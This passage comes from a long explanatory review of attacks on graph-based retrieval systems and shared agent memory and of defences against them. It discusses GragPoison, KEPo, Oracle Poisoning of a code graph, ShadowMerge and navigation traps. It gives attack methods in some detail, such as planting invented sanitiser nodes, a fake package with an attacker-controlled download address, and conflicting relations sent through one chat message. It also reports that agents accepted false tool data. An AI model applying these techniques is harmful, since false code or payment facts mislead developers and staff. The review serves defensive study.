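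The 60 words are less than 0.05% of the document by the paper's count. For the targeted attack, the published figure of under 0.06% is for the smallest edit, and the averages range from 0.16% to 0.81%. All of these percentages may be too low, because the paper's word totals could be character counts. The paper counts 94,496 words in *The Little Prince*, which has fewer than 20,000.

### Why the success rates do not form a ranking

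The figures of 89% for GragPoison, 72% for KEPo and 93% for the targeted edits measure different things. GragPoison's figure counts any wrong answer, KEPo's counts only the answer the attacker chose, and the targeted edits start from a document the system already trusts. The search method can also affect the score more than the choice of attack does. In KEPo's tests on MuSiQue, PoisonedRAG scored 54% against GraphRAG's local search and 6% against its global search. Chen and colleagues also tested GragPoison, and KEPo did better on average, but they rebuilt GragPoison from its published description and allowed it one text per target.

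*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis that is not peer-reviewed, compared two attacks that planted false values in the same LightRAG system, built on UK building guidance. It counted either attack as successful only if the attacker's value appeared in the answer and the correct one did not. With five passages per target, a PoisonedRAG-style attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions and an adapted version of GragPoison on 22.

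This is the reverse of the order Liang and colleagues found. But the adapted version relied on the claim that a different rule applied, rather than that the rule had changed, so it lacked the dates that mattered so much in the original.

The thesis also tested three forged notices of a 2026 amendment, which worked rather like KEPo's histories. All 18 answers gave the false value as the current rule, so a builder following them would have used the wrong figure. None counted as a successful attack, because each answer also mentioned the old value, and ten were marked correct.

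The three attack papers used older models. Liang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues used the 2024 models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues also tested LightRAG with four other answering models, including Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and attack success on each dataset stayed within five points whichever model they used. The thesis used a 2026 DeepSeek model and found lower success rates, but its documents and scoring also differed, so the model may not be the reason.

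### Defences that read the text or the question

Several of the tested defences operate on the user's question. Rewording it reduced GragPoison's success by at most three points and KEPo's by less than one, because a reworded question still names the same entities and leads to the same part of the graph.

Chen and colleagues also tried telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text and, separately, filtering out suspicious commands. KEPo's text contains no commands, and its success rate on the story questions fell only from 41.6% to 41.5% with the first defense and 41.0% with the second.

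Text filters often look for high perplexity because planted text is expected to read oddly. On GragPoison texts written by GPT-4o, this approach did barely better than guessing. On texts written by the smaller Llama 3.1-8B, a filter that caught 80% of the poisoned text also flagged 60% of the clean text. Wen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, a language-model detector and a check for changes in meaning, and none caught more than 12% of the altered passages. These methods all examine each passage by itself, but the damage comes from how passages connect.

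Liang and colleagues also let the answering model use its own knowledge, which lowered the attack success rate by up to six percentage points. Another defense generated three answers and checked their reasoning for disagreements. It prevented roughly 10% of attacks on geographical and medical questions, but none on cyber-security questions.

### Defences that use sources and structure

Labelling sources by trust worked better. When Liang and colleagues rated clean passages 5 out of 5 for trustworthiness and planted ones 3, GragPoison's success on MuSiQue fell from 89% to 46%. But they already knew which passages were planted, and a company would have to judge its sources without knowing this.

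The thesis tested a stricter form of provenance, in which a filter favoured chunks from documents on an official list. Against the adapted GragPoison, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 16% to 2% and raised correct answers to the poisoned questions from 42% to 86%. A few attacks still worked because the filter checked text chunks but not the descriptions of entities and relations that the model had written from them. Those descriptions didn't record their source documents. In both of the successful attacks examined, the descriptions contained the false claim.

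A defence that refuses to answer can also look better than it is when judged only by attack success rate. The thesis also tested a defence that checked each answer against its cited evidence and withheld anything it couldn't confirm. Used alone, this check cut attack success to 5%, but the system refused 72% of the poisoned questions, and its accuracy on clean ones fell from 90% to 15%.

Two peer-reviewed defences from 2025 apply to plain text retrieval. *GRADA*, by Zheng, Gema and colleagues, relies on the fact that planted documents tend to resemble the question but not the honest documents retrieved with them. *ReliabilityRAG* looks for a consistent majority among the retrieved documents and gives weight to signals of reliability such as search ranking. Both compare whole documents, which is harder once GraphRAG has blended several sources into one description. KEPo's texts might also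 pass GRADA's similarity test because they repeat true facts.

HoG-GRAG (Noughabi, 2026) is a peer-reviewed defence specific to GraphRAG. It splits a question into ordered steps, checks each step for inconsistencies that poisoning might cause, and repairs the affected part of the retrieved graph. For the Stuxnet question, it could check the link to the technique separately from the link to the countermeasure. Poisoning would be harder for it to detect if a forged history explained away the inconsistency.

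A later defence, *DMI-RAG* by Fei, Fei and colleagues, fine-tunes the answering model itself, Qwen-7B, on clean and corrupted graphs. The training rewards answers based on clean facts over answers based on altered ones. It also teaches the model to treat harmless variations of a graph as alike and corrupted versions as different. A second model produces increasingly confusing corruptions as the answering model improves.

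The trained model's exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, fell from 46.2% to 39.8% when 30% of the graph's links were corrupted. The best competing method's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 30.2%. The gain in robustness is large, but training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 high-end graphics processors, and answers took 38% longer.

The defence DMI-RAG has so far appeared only as a conference poster, and Fei and colleagues didn't test it on planted documents. Their tests assume an attacker who can add, delete and alter links in the graph directly, which someone who only publishes documents can't do. The GragPoison and KEPo attacks also build plausible clusters of new claims rather than scattering errors across the graph.

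## What happens when an attacker can write to the knowledge graph directly?

An attacker who can write to the graph's database avoids most of the obstacles that weaken planted documents. The false claim doesn't pass through an extraction model that might drop it, and the attacker can overwrite the true fact instead of adding a claim that conflicts with it, so Ana's assistant would find only Account 2.

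Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested this kind of attack in detail in their Oracle Poisoning study of May 2026. The name refers to agents treating the graph as an oracle, a source whose answers they accept without checking.

### A code graph with 42 million nodes

The researchers had permission to attack a working system as part of an internal security assessment. The system stores software as a graph of about 42 million nodes, including functions, classes and packages. The links between them record facts such as which function calls which. When a developer asks an agent about the code, the agent queries the graph through an MCP tool. The database returns exact matches, so a false entry doesn't have to outrank other entries to reach the agent.

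Write access was easy to get. The MCP tools connected through one shared database session that didn't distinguish between users, so anyone who could log in could run commands that changed the graph. An outsider might trick a logged-in user into running a prepared query, or break into the software that loads data into the graph.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list five preconditions and consider any system that meets all of them potentially vulnerable:

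1. Agents query a structured store of data.
2. The attacker can write to it, commonly because tools share one set of database credentials.
3. Individual entries carry no provenance.
4. Agents treat query results as true.
5. Nothing compares the entries with the original source.

The first and fourth apply to almost any agent that gets its facts from a database, so a defender mostly has the other three to work on. From public documentation, the researchers judged that Sourcegraph, a code search product, meets all five when used with its Cody assistant, and that three other products meet some of them only partly. They didn't attack any of the four products.

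Their formal definition starts from a graph G = (V, E, P), where V is the nodes, E the links and P the properties stored on them. The attacker turns it into

G′ = (V ∪ Vₚ, E ∪ Eₚ, P′)

where Vₚ and Eₚ are the planted nodes and links and P′ includes any altered properties. An agent A sees the graph only through a tool protocol T. The attack succeeds if

A(T(G′)) ≠ A(T(G))

and the agent's reasoning about G′ is internally consistent. The formula leaves out deletions, although the attacker in the paper can make them. Because a model's answers vary between runs, one changed answer also doesn't establish the inequality.

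### An invented function and an altered one

The main example concerns SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into an ordinary input, such as a search box, and the program runs them. Programs can guard against this with a sanitiser, a function that cleans the input first. The researchers added three function nodes to the graph and linked them into a chain of calls:

request handler → input sanitiser → database query

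The sanitiser doesn't exist in the real code. Before the attack, the agent found no entry for the request handler and said it couldn't confirm any sanitisation. Afterwards, it followed the chain and concluded that the risk of SQL injection "appears to be mitigated". A developer who relied on that answer might release a program with no protection against SQL injection.

In a follow-up test, the agent also had results from the development records, which did not mention the sanitiser. It kept its conclusion and explained the absence by saying that not all code changes are tracked there.

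The agent's reasoning was consistent, but its low standard of proof contributed to the error along with the false data. A function's name and description show what someone meant it to do, and a careful reviewer would want to read the code before calling a risk mitigated.

Four other attacks also worked by adding nodes. In one, the agent recommended a fake package, version 99.0.1, as the latest release, with a download address that the attacker controlled. The five attacks used 19 nodes in total, which the researchers deleted afterwards.

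In a sixth attack, the attacker edits a genuine function's properties to mark its database queries as protected against injection and its code as reviewed by the security team. The node has an authentic history, and the number of nodes and links in the graph stays the same. Changing the account on Supplier A's record would be a similar attack.

The researchers tested this attack only in prompts and altered no existing data in the working system. They showed the falsified properties to three models, 30 times each, and the models accepted them in every valid trial.

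### How often models believed the false chain

To measure how often models accept the invented sanitiser as real, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool for querying a code graph. They asked each model 30 times whether SQL injection was mitigated in the request handler, and told it to answer yes or no with a brief justification. The model chose to call the tool, received the three false nodes and answered. One of the 270 trials timed out. According to the published count, the models accepted the false claim in all of the other 269.

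This count includes six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the raters first marked as "mixed", then moved to "trusts" because the model accepted the claim and only added caveats. Without that change, the model's rate is 80% and the total is 263 out of 269. The change seems reasonable, since a developer would read all six answers as a yes. But 30 acceptances in 30 trials are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 88%, so a result of "100%" doesn't show that a model never doubts the data.

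The wording of the question mattered much more. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the function's security in general, trust fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models hedged instead of committing to a verdict. Hedging is safer than a confident yes, but a model can hedge without suspecting that anyone has tampered with the graph. Ana's request resembles the direct question, because the assistant has to choose an account to pay.

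The quality of the forgery also made a large difference. The table shows results for the same three models when asked the direct question, with the data supplied either through the tool or as text in the prompt.

| Planted data | Trust through the tool | Trust as text |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious name, such as one containing "hack" | 0% | 0% |
| Sensible name, but a detail such as the file type is wrong | 15–32% | 0% |
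| Correct naming style and a reference to OWASP, a well-known web security organisation | 100% | 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0% for the other two |
| The same, plus invented code reviews, tests and audits | 100% | 100% |

The third row is described in the published version as using the strict count, which can't be right for Claude Sonnet 4.6 if its strict rate was 80%. The steep rise from the second row to the third is still clear. An attacker who can read the graph can copy its naming style, so reaching the third level takes little skill.

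Convincing names didn't make every attack succeed. When the planted nodes presented plainly insecure code, such as code with passwords written into it, as an approved pattern, three models each accepted it in only zero to two of ten trials. The models could recognise the bad code even when the graph labelled it as approved. A false account number is harder to detect because it looks much like a real one.

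### Does a tool result carry more weight than text?

GPT-5.1 accepted the false chain every time it arrived through a tool, but never when it was pasted as text. The researchers conclude that tests using pasted text can make a model look safer than it is. That's a sensible warning for anyone testing an agent, but the evidence for a general effect is weaker.

GPT-4o accepted the claim every time by either route, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly every time. GPT-5.1's resistance to text also depended on how the nodes were named. In another set of text trials, it trusted the false chain 100% of the time when the node names began with a label marking them as a security test, and 0% of the time without the label, the opposite of what one would expect. The published prompts for the text and tool tests also differ in wording, which may have affected the results along with the route.

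A further experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied four features of the input, with ten trials for each of the 16 combinations. The model always accepted the claim when it came in the user's message or when a tool returned it as structured data. When a tool returned it as plain text, acceptance ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the other features.

Other work also finds that models rely too much on tools, though at lower rates. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the results of a web search, a code executor and a second language model acting as an assistant. On average across 14 models, agents adopted the false result in more than a third of cases for every tool, and in 68% for web search. Sometimes an agent questioned the result or even stated the correct answer in its reasoning. False results also often replaced answers that agents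 had got right without tools. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading feedback can leave an agent worse off than no tool feedback.

### What the tests leave open

The 42-million-node graph and the 269 trials belong to different parts of the study. In most trials, the tool returned the same three nodes whatever the model's query. Those trials test whether a model accepts planted data once it receives it, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent would find that data in a huge graph. The researchers repeated the test with a live Neo4j database that held the false nodes and got the same rates. The attacks on the working system showed that an agent can find planted nodes there, but they were demonstrations rather than repeated trials.

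These results all come from one company's code graph. A payment graph might have stricter entry checks or different queries. Model providers also update their systems often, so the rates for particular models may change.

The study has no human baseline either. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues acknowledge that a security analyst who saw the same three nodes might have believed them too. If so, the fault lies with the database, and better models would do little to fix it. People who check a function by reading the source code have an advantage over an agent limited to the graph, but that is because they can see more, not because they reason better.

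### Adding false links without removing true ones

*RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker attacker who can read the whole graph and add triples but can't delete or change existing ones. Each new triple has to use entities and relation types that the graph already contains, which makes it harder to spot. The attacker knows the question but not the correct answer, and can't see the system that will answer it.

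For each question, a language model generates five wrong but plausible answers. A second model, trained on graphs, predicts which sequence of relations the system will probably follow. The attacker then starts from the entity in the question, follows all but the last relation, and adds a final link to a wrong answer. For example, if a question asks which language is spoken in the country where the politician Michelle Bachelet held office, the path runs from Bachelet to Chile to a language, so the attacker might add a link from Chile to Italian.

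The attacker could add up to 20 triples per question. On WebQSP, a set of 1,628 test questions, a system called RoG gave exactly the right set of answers 46% of the time before the attack and 9% afterwards. Adding the same number of random triples lowered the score only to 41%, so most of the drop came from where the attacker placed the triples.

Exact match overstates the attack's effect because it marks an otherwise correct list wrong for a single extra wrong answer. At least one right answer still appeared for 76% of the questions, down from 86%. One of the attacker's answers came first for 43% of the questions, which is a stricter measure of harm. The researchers also added their triples to small extracts of about 4,200 triples per question, where a retriever searches far less data than in a full graph.

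Three other systems lost less, including GCR, which fell from 44% to 35%. GCR uses a graph-trained model to propose answers and a general-purpose model to choose among them, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this separation helped.

### Taking away write access

The simplest defence is to connect the agent's tools to the database with a read-only account. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that this stops both planted nodes and altered properties, works with any model and raises no false alarms. But it only blocks changes made through the agent's tools. A clerk with a database password can still edit Supplier A's record, and so can anyone who controls the software that loads new data.

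Companies may have to turn on read-only mode themselves. Neo4j's *Tools*, the documentation for its MCP server, lists the mode as off by default. With the mode off, the server offers a tool that can run any write command, though the documentation advises using that tool only in development. Couchbase's *Read-Only Mode* describes the opposite default for another kind of database, where an administrator has to enable writing.

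A read-only setting in the tool is also weaker than a read-only database account. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2626* (2026) reports that users of a separate MCP server from Neo4j Labs could bypass its read-only mode in versions before 0.6.0 by calling certain stored procedures, which are small programs kept in the database. The advisory rates the flaw as low severity, and version 0.6.0 tightened the checks. It also warns that the only way to guarantee what the server can do is to limit the permissions of its database credentials. With those limits in place, the database rejects writes even if the tool's check fails.

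### Asking the model to be more suspicious

Several of the defences that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested leave the false data in place and try to get the agent to detect it. The easiest to implement was adding stern instructions to the system prompt, such as to verify every tool response independently, but this had no measurable effect. The models mentioned the instruction in their reasoning but still accepted the data. In the standard test they had only one tool, so they had nothing to verify the data against.

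Showing the agent an earlier copy of the graph helped it spot invented nodes, because a sanitiser that was missing from the old copy looked suspicious when it appeared in the new one. The earlier copy didn't help with altered properties, where trust stayed between 97% and 100%. Programmers fix security problems all the time, so a record that changes from "unprotected" to "protected" looks like a routine fix, and a change to a supplier's bank would look just as normal.

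The researchers also tried challenging each model after its first answer. When a generic challenge asked it to reconsider the quality of its evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised doubts about the data in every trial, whether the data was poisoned or clean. GPT-5-mini did so in 97% of trials with either kind of data, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73%. The doubts raised by this challenge therefore couldn't be used to detect poisoning.

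When a more specific challenge asked whether an attacker could have inserted the sanitiser node, the three models caught the attack in 97 to 100% of trials in the tool-based test. The study gives no false-alarm rate for this version, so the models may have been deferring to the suggestion and would have flagged a genuine node too. The tool's fixed response may also have raised the detection rate, since a model that queried again would have received the same answer every time. In any case, someone who already suspects a particular node can look it up in the source code.

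### Checking a second source

Letting the agent make that check itself worked much better than telling it to be careful. The researchers added a tool that searched the source code and showed that the sanitiser wasn't there. With the graph alone, all three models had trusted the false chain every time. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never simply trusted it, and GPT-5-mini did so in two of its eight valid trials. Most answers pointed out the contradiction or rejected the claim in the graph.

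With ten trials per model, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 30%. The second tool's result was also unusually clear. In the earlier test with development records, a lack of supporting evidence hadn't changed the agent's conclusion. A second source therefore seems to work best when it would certainly contain the fact if the fact were true, as source code would contain a real function.

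Two sources help only if the attacker can't easily corrupt both. In the code example, the attacker would also have to plant a file in the source code, where other programmers normally review changes. If Ana's company checked its supplier graph against a spreadsheet exported from that graph, the check would add nothing.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give a formal test for this. They record how each piece of information was derived and trace it back to its roots, the original sources that depend on nothing else in the record. If Rᵤ and Rᵥ are the accepted roots of two claims u and v, the claims count as independent only if

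Rᵤ ≠ ∅, Rᵥ ≠ ∅ and Rᵤ ∩ Rᵥ = ∅

Each of the two claims needs at least one accepted root, and they can't share any. The forged factoring letter might produce a triple in the supplier graph, a line in a summary and a note in the payment system. All three have the letter as their root, even though they look like separate confirmations. A phone call to Supplier A has a different root if the company already had the number before the letter arrived.

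This test doesn't identify who is behind the roots, so two letters forged by the same person still have two roots. Many statistical methods for combining sources have a similar problem because they estimate reliability from how often sources agree. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which corrupted detectors all tend to make the same error. Their agreement then makes the false answer look better supported.

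### What a signature on a fact can prove

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also propose attaching signed provenance to each entry in the graph, though they haven't built or tested it. The software that creates an entry would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry does, and sign the hash with a private key. The signature would tie the entry to a specific event, such as a code change or an administrator's action. Anyone with the matching public key could then check the entry before relying on it.

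*MemLineage* (2026), a design for agent memory, gives one example of such a record, with fields for the content, who wrote it, a hash of the original data, a trust level, the earlier entries it came from and the time of writing. The signature covers every other field, so nobody can raise the trust level or change the author without being detected.

Suppose the company's supplier software signed the triple linking Supplier A to Account 1. Without being able to use the signing key, an attacker who changed the account directly in the database couldn't produce a valid signature for the new version, so the assistant could refuse to use it. This would catch the altered properties that graph history misses, but the assistant would have to reject unsigned entries, not just flag them. Signatures on individual entries also don't reveal deletions. If Supplier A has since changed banks, an attacker could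 restore the old entry with its old signature. That signature would still be valid, so the system would also need to check which version was current.

Even a perfect signature proves only where a claim came from. He and Yu treat authenticity as separate from truth, so they don't assume a statement is correct because a store admitted it or its author was verified. Their test suite has 19 cases in which an agent could make an unsafe claim about its history or its user. A rule that only attached source labels allowed the unsafe claim in 18 cases, while their full set of checks on evidence, dates and permissions allowed it in none. They wrote the cases by hand to test the rules and ran no language model, so the result is weak evidence of how often a real agent would fail.

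In Ana's company, the extraction software could read the forged factoring letter, create the false billing link and sign it. The record would accurately name the letter as the source, and the signature would pass every check. Someone would still have to ask Supplier A whether it had sent the letter.

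## Can an ordinary user poison a graph that agents share as memory?

Someone without a database password or a place to publish documents may still be able to talk to the agent. If an office shares the agent's graph memory, one person's remark can change the answer a colleague gets weeks later.

Earlier attacks on agent memory mainly targeted records kept as plain text. AgentPoison (2024) planted examples that the agent would retrieve when a later request contained a trigger, and MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary queries to carry out its attack. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, May 2026) presents an attack designed for memory stored as a graph.

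The attacker has a normal user account and sends one ordinary message. They can't see the graph, search it directly or access anyone else's session. But they know that users share a memory, can guess a question another user will ask, and can work out the right answer from public sources.

### Three hurdles for a false remark

Suppose everyone at Ana's company shares the assistant's memory, which holds the triple (Supplier A, is paid to, Account 1). Ben, a colleague in Marketing, mentions to the assistant that Supplier A is now paid through Account 2.

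The memory software first has to extract a relation from Ben's remark. It might ignore the remark or record only that Ben talked about Supplier A.

It then has to merge the new relation into the existing graph. This means recognising that Ben's "Supplier A" is a node it already has, and that "takes its payments at" means the same as "is paid to". An unusual name for the company can make this step fail, as it can with a planted document.

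Finally, the software has to retrieve the relation when Ana asks where to send the money. It gathers relations around the entities in her question and passes only the highest-ranked ones to the model, up to a limit of ten in Luo and colleagues' main tests.

Let E, M and R be the events that the software extracts, merges and retrieves the false relation. The chance of getting it in front of the model is

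Pr(E, M and R) = Pr(E) × Pr(M | E) × Pr(R | E and M)

Luo and colleagues write this with two factors because they treat extraction and merging as one event. Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

In a made-up example, a careless remark might have an 80% chance of being extracted, a 70% chance of then being merged and a 50% chance of then being retrieved, for an overall chance of 28%. Perfect retrieval would only double that to 56%, whereas raising all three chances to 95% would give 86%. An attacker therefore has to plan for all three steps, and a defender can help a lot by making any one of them unreliable for false relations.

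### Two values on one relation

ShadowMerge overcomes the hurdles by giving the false relation the same anchor and relation channel as the true one, but a conflicting value. The anchor is an entity that the victim's question will mention, here Supplier A. The relation channel is the set of relation names that the memory treats as equivalent, or retrieves together, for that anchor. For example, "is paid to" and "takes its payments at" could belong to the same channel. The conflicting value here is Account 2.

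If the true relation is (a, r, v), the attacker wants the memory to store (a, r′, v′), where r′ is in the same channel as r and v′ contradicts v.

An ordinary database that stores one account number per supplier must either reject Account 2 or overwrite Account 1. The graph memories that Luo and colleagues studied can keep both. Ana's question then retrieves both, and the model has to pick one, often without information about who supplied each number or whether anyone checked it.

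To prepare a message, the attacker first chooses an anchor that future questions are likely to involve, then a relation and a value that will conflict with the true ones, and finally wording that the memory is likely to extract and retrieve. The attacker can't see the real memory, so they practise on public text and substitute software. Luo and colleagues put the cost of preparing a message with GPT-4o at about half a US cent.

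### What the tests found

The researchers built assistants on Mem0, a widely used memory framework, for three public datasets. PubMedQA contains medical research questions, and WebShop contains shopping tasks. The third, ToolEmu, simulates tool use, and the researchers used only its risky tasks, such as bank transfers and file sharing.

The evaluation consisted of 113 experiments, each with a different anchor. Every experiment started with 20 messages about other things and one genuine message involving the anchor, followed by the attacker's message. The assistant then answered five questions related to the anchor (565 across all experiments) and ten unrelated ones. GPT-5.5 ran the assistants and extracted the relations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, with instructions to count any mixed or uncertain answer as a failed attack.

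| Attack | PubMedQA | WebShop | ToolEmu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0% | 29.3% |
| GragPoison, adapted | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

ShadowMerge beat the best rival by 50.3 points on average, although its lead over MINJA on the shopping tasks was only 17.5 points. The comparison also puts the older attacks at a disadvantage. The researchers compressed MINJA, which normally builds up over several steps, into a single message, and they ran GragPoison through chat instead of planted documents. The table shows that those attacks transfer badly to shared graph memory, but versions redesigned for it might do better.

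Answers to unrelated questions were 97.3% correct after ShadowMerge, compared with 98.4% without it, so a general accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

On average, the memory extracted the false relation in 95.8% of cases, merged it beside the right entity in all of those, and retrieved it in 94.8% of cases overall. Since 93.8% of the attacks succeeded, the model followed the false relation about 99% of the time once it was retrieved. For the adapted GragPoison, which reached the model in 57.9% of cases, the same calculation gives about 75%. The ToolEmu assistants did worst, even though they had instructions to verify key details before any high-risk action.

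But the true value had little support in these tests. The memory held only one genuine message about the anchor, and it was older than the false one. When the memory retrieved the false relation, that relation ranked first 91.6% of the time. A real office memory might contain records of dozens of past payments to Account 1. The attack still succeeded 90% of the time when the researchers increased the background messages from 20 to 40, but those messages were about other subjects and added no support for the true value.

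They tested which parts of the attack mattered on a smaller sample of ten anchors per dataset. The full attack succeeded 91.3% of the time on this sample. Replacing the choice of anchor, the design of the conflict or the final wording with a cruder version cut that to 54–57%. On the ToolEmu tasks, success fell from 92% to 12% when they only paraphrased the false relation instead of tuning the message to be extracted and retrieved.

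Changing the model that answered the questions made little difference. The attack succeeded at least 95% of the time with both DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the model that built the graph mattered slightly more, and the rate fell to 86% with DeepSeek. The researchers also tested Graphiti, another graph memory, on the ten ToolEmu anchors. It extracted the false relation every time but merged it in the right place only 80% of the time, which was also the attack's success rate.

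### How far the results carry over

The attack only works as described if Ben and Ana share a memory. The researchers switched off ordinary text memory, so the assistants had only graph relations to use. The tests ran in controlled deployments, with simulated tools and a fresh memory for each anchor. The researchers also mention repeat runs. If they repeated failed attacks, the success rate for a single message would be lower than the published one.

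Luo and colleagues describe Mem0's graph as having named relations, which fits an earlier version of the product. Mem0's current documentation, *Graph Memory*, describes a built-in graph that links memories mentioning the same entity but doesn't record how entities are related, so it has no relation channel in the paper's sense. Mem0 says the open-source edition no longer has graph memory.

The underlying problem could remain after the redesign. Mem0's *Platform*, a migration guide, explains that the new system only adds facts, never overwriting or deleting them, and relies on search to rank current information higher. That ranking might favor Ben's false update if it looked more current than the truth. But the new graph links entities only across memories that belong to the same user, so Ben's remark would not reach Ana unless the company files everyone's conversations under one user.

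### Why a schema check accepts the false account

A schema sets out which types of entity and relation a graph may contain. Ana's company could require every "is paid to" link to run from a registered supplier to a valid account number. This rule would catch a link from a supplier to a street address, but the false triple (Supplier A, is paid to, Account 2) would pass because it has the same form as the true one.

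A stricter schema could allow only one account per supplier. This would expose the conflict but couldn't settle which account is right. A strict schema may even help ShadowMerge, since the attack depends on the memory filing the false relation under the same name as the true one. In *Structure Is Not Security*, Truta (2026) also argues that structural validation gives false assurance in graph memory. The source is the abstract of a talk scheduled for November, and it gives no measurements.

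Checks on content have the same weakness. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted plainly worded false statements in a text memory, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. The false statements were 1.2% of the memory and cut the accuracy of its answers from 85% to 30%. A four-stage filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections let through all 360 false memories. Karunanidhi points out that a filter would need to know the correct answers already to recognise false ones, which would make the memory unnecessary.

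Checking each record as an agent saves it can also miss poisoning. *MemPoison* (2026) found that some harm appears only when the agent retrieves several records together.

### Separate memories for each user

Luo and colleagues tested only one defence, rephrasing the attacker's message before the memory processed it. The attack's average success rate stayed at 91.3%, because a faithful paraphrase still contains the same supplier, relation and account. They also suggest several untested measures, including checks on conflicts, on who may write what and on what other users can see.

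Giving each user a separate memory should stop the cross-user attack, because Ana's assistant would never retrieve remarks stored in Ben's memory. This follows from the attack's assumptions, but it needs testing in real products, where a shared summary or a wrongly set user ID could reconnect the memories. Separate memories also don't protect Ana from a false statement that her own assistant saves from a supplier's email.

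The drawback is that colleagues can no longer learn from each other. In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in long two-person conversations, where more than half of the questions needed something the other person had said. Refusing everything the other person wrote lowered the share of needed records among the top five results by 17.9 percentage points, from 39.5%.

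A compromise is to give people private memories and a shared one with stricter rules. *AIM* (2026) describes a 2025 design of this kind, Collaborative Memory, which stores the permissions of users and agents as a separate graph. *AIM* also notes that no existing benchmark tests whether systems sort private memories from shared ones correctly.

Saving less to memory can also help. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents running the same model and found that attacks succeeded much less often against OpenClaw, which had the more cautious policy on what to save.

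### Catching the conflict when it arrives

A memory system can check whether each new relation contradicts the ones it already holds. It also needs a rule for handling the conflicts it finds, and setting that rule is harder than detecting them.

Letting the newest value win is a natural way for a memory to keep up with changes, but it gives the last speaker control over what the memory treats as current. Graphiti marks a fact as expired when a later message contradicts it. When Fei and colleagues added one contradicting message from the other speaker, Graphiti expired the true fact for 158 of 187 targets, while an unrelated message expired none. When an application then searched only unexpired facts, 64% of its previously correct answers became wrong. Discarding every fact that the attacker had supported didn't prevent this, because the attacker's message had already expired the true fact.

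Graphiti doesn't record whose message caused an expiry. When the researchers recorded this and applied each expiry only to the person who caused it, just one of the 66 previously correct answers went wrong. With that change, Ben could expire Account 1 for himself but not for Ana. If Ben had told the truth, though, Ana's assistant would keep using an out-of-date account until someone she trusts updated it.

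Another rule is to keep both values and flag the disagreement. Cognee's documentation shows how its memory product can add a "contradicts" link between two facts, with a reason and a confidence score. In its example, two reports give different budgets for a project, and the agent tells the user about the conflict instead of choosing a number. That would suit Ana well if the assistant also held the payment until she answered. However, the example is a tutorial and doesn't test the feature against an attacker. An attacker could also create conflicts on purpose to stop payments to Supplier A.

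### Labels that show who said it

A source label, a simple form of provenance, could show the assistant that Account 2 came from Ben. Whether that helps depends on what the label records and how the system uses it.

Karunanidhi tested labels that record which channel a statement came through, using a text memory that his own company develops. The search ranked statements from trusted channels higher. At the default setting, this made no measurable difference. A much heavier weighting raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted material was harmless. But when the evidence needed for the right answer also came through an untrusted channel, the same weighting excluded that evidence completely and accuracy fell to 4%.

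These labels would not have flagged Ben, because the system trusts what users say and distrusts what tools and websites return. That makes sense for an assistant with one user, but in a shared memory the label has to identify the person, and the system has to know what that person is entitled to change. The system also has to keep the label when the agent rewrites a statement. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent's own summary can hide that the content came from an untrusted page.

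Ana's company could use such labels to let anyone in the office comment on a supplier's service, but let only the people who maintain the supplier records change an "is paid to" link. Ben's remark would then fail to change the link, however he worded it. The same remark would still work if it came from one of those people or from someone using their account.

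## Can false links mislead an agent even when it believes no false claim?

Suppose Ana asks her assistant who ultimately owns Supplier A. The assistant starts at the supplier's record and follows "is owned by" links until it reaches a person. An attacker could add invented holding companies that own one another in a circle. The assistant could then run out of steps before finding the real owner, even though it might never accept a wrong answer.

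In a navigation attack, invented nodes form either a cycle, which brings the agent back to where it started, or a dead end. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both navigation attacks and ordinary false claims to find out whether agents that resist one also resist the other.

### An attacker between the agent and its tools

The attacker in this threat model changes the agent's answer by altering what tools return, but can't see or change the agent's system prompt, weights or internal state. A tool provider can alter results directly, while someone who publishes web pages can only influence what a search tool finds.

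The researchers' test system, POTEMKIN, intercepts each tool result, alters it and passes it on to the agent. In the belief tests, the agent judged whether a claim was true after retrieving ten passages, of which one, three or five were misleading. In the navigation tests, the agent reviewed the research literature on a topic, and POTEMKIN added fake papers to the search results whose reference lists led to more fake papers.

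The study uses three measures:

- drift rate = wrong verdicts ÷ all verdicts given
- entry rate = runs that visit at least one fake paper ÷ all runs
- step-budget waste = visits to fake papers ÷ all visits to papers

In one published trace, Qwen2.5-72B was looking for influential papers on Adam, a method for training neural networks. It made three visits to fake papers, including one return to the fake survey where it had entered the trap. The reported waste of 75% implies a single visit to a real paper:

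3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

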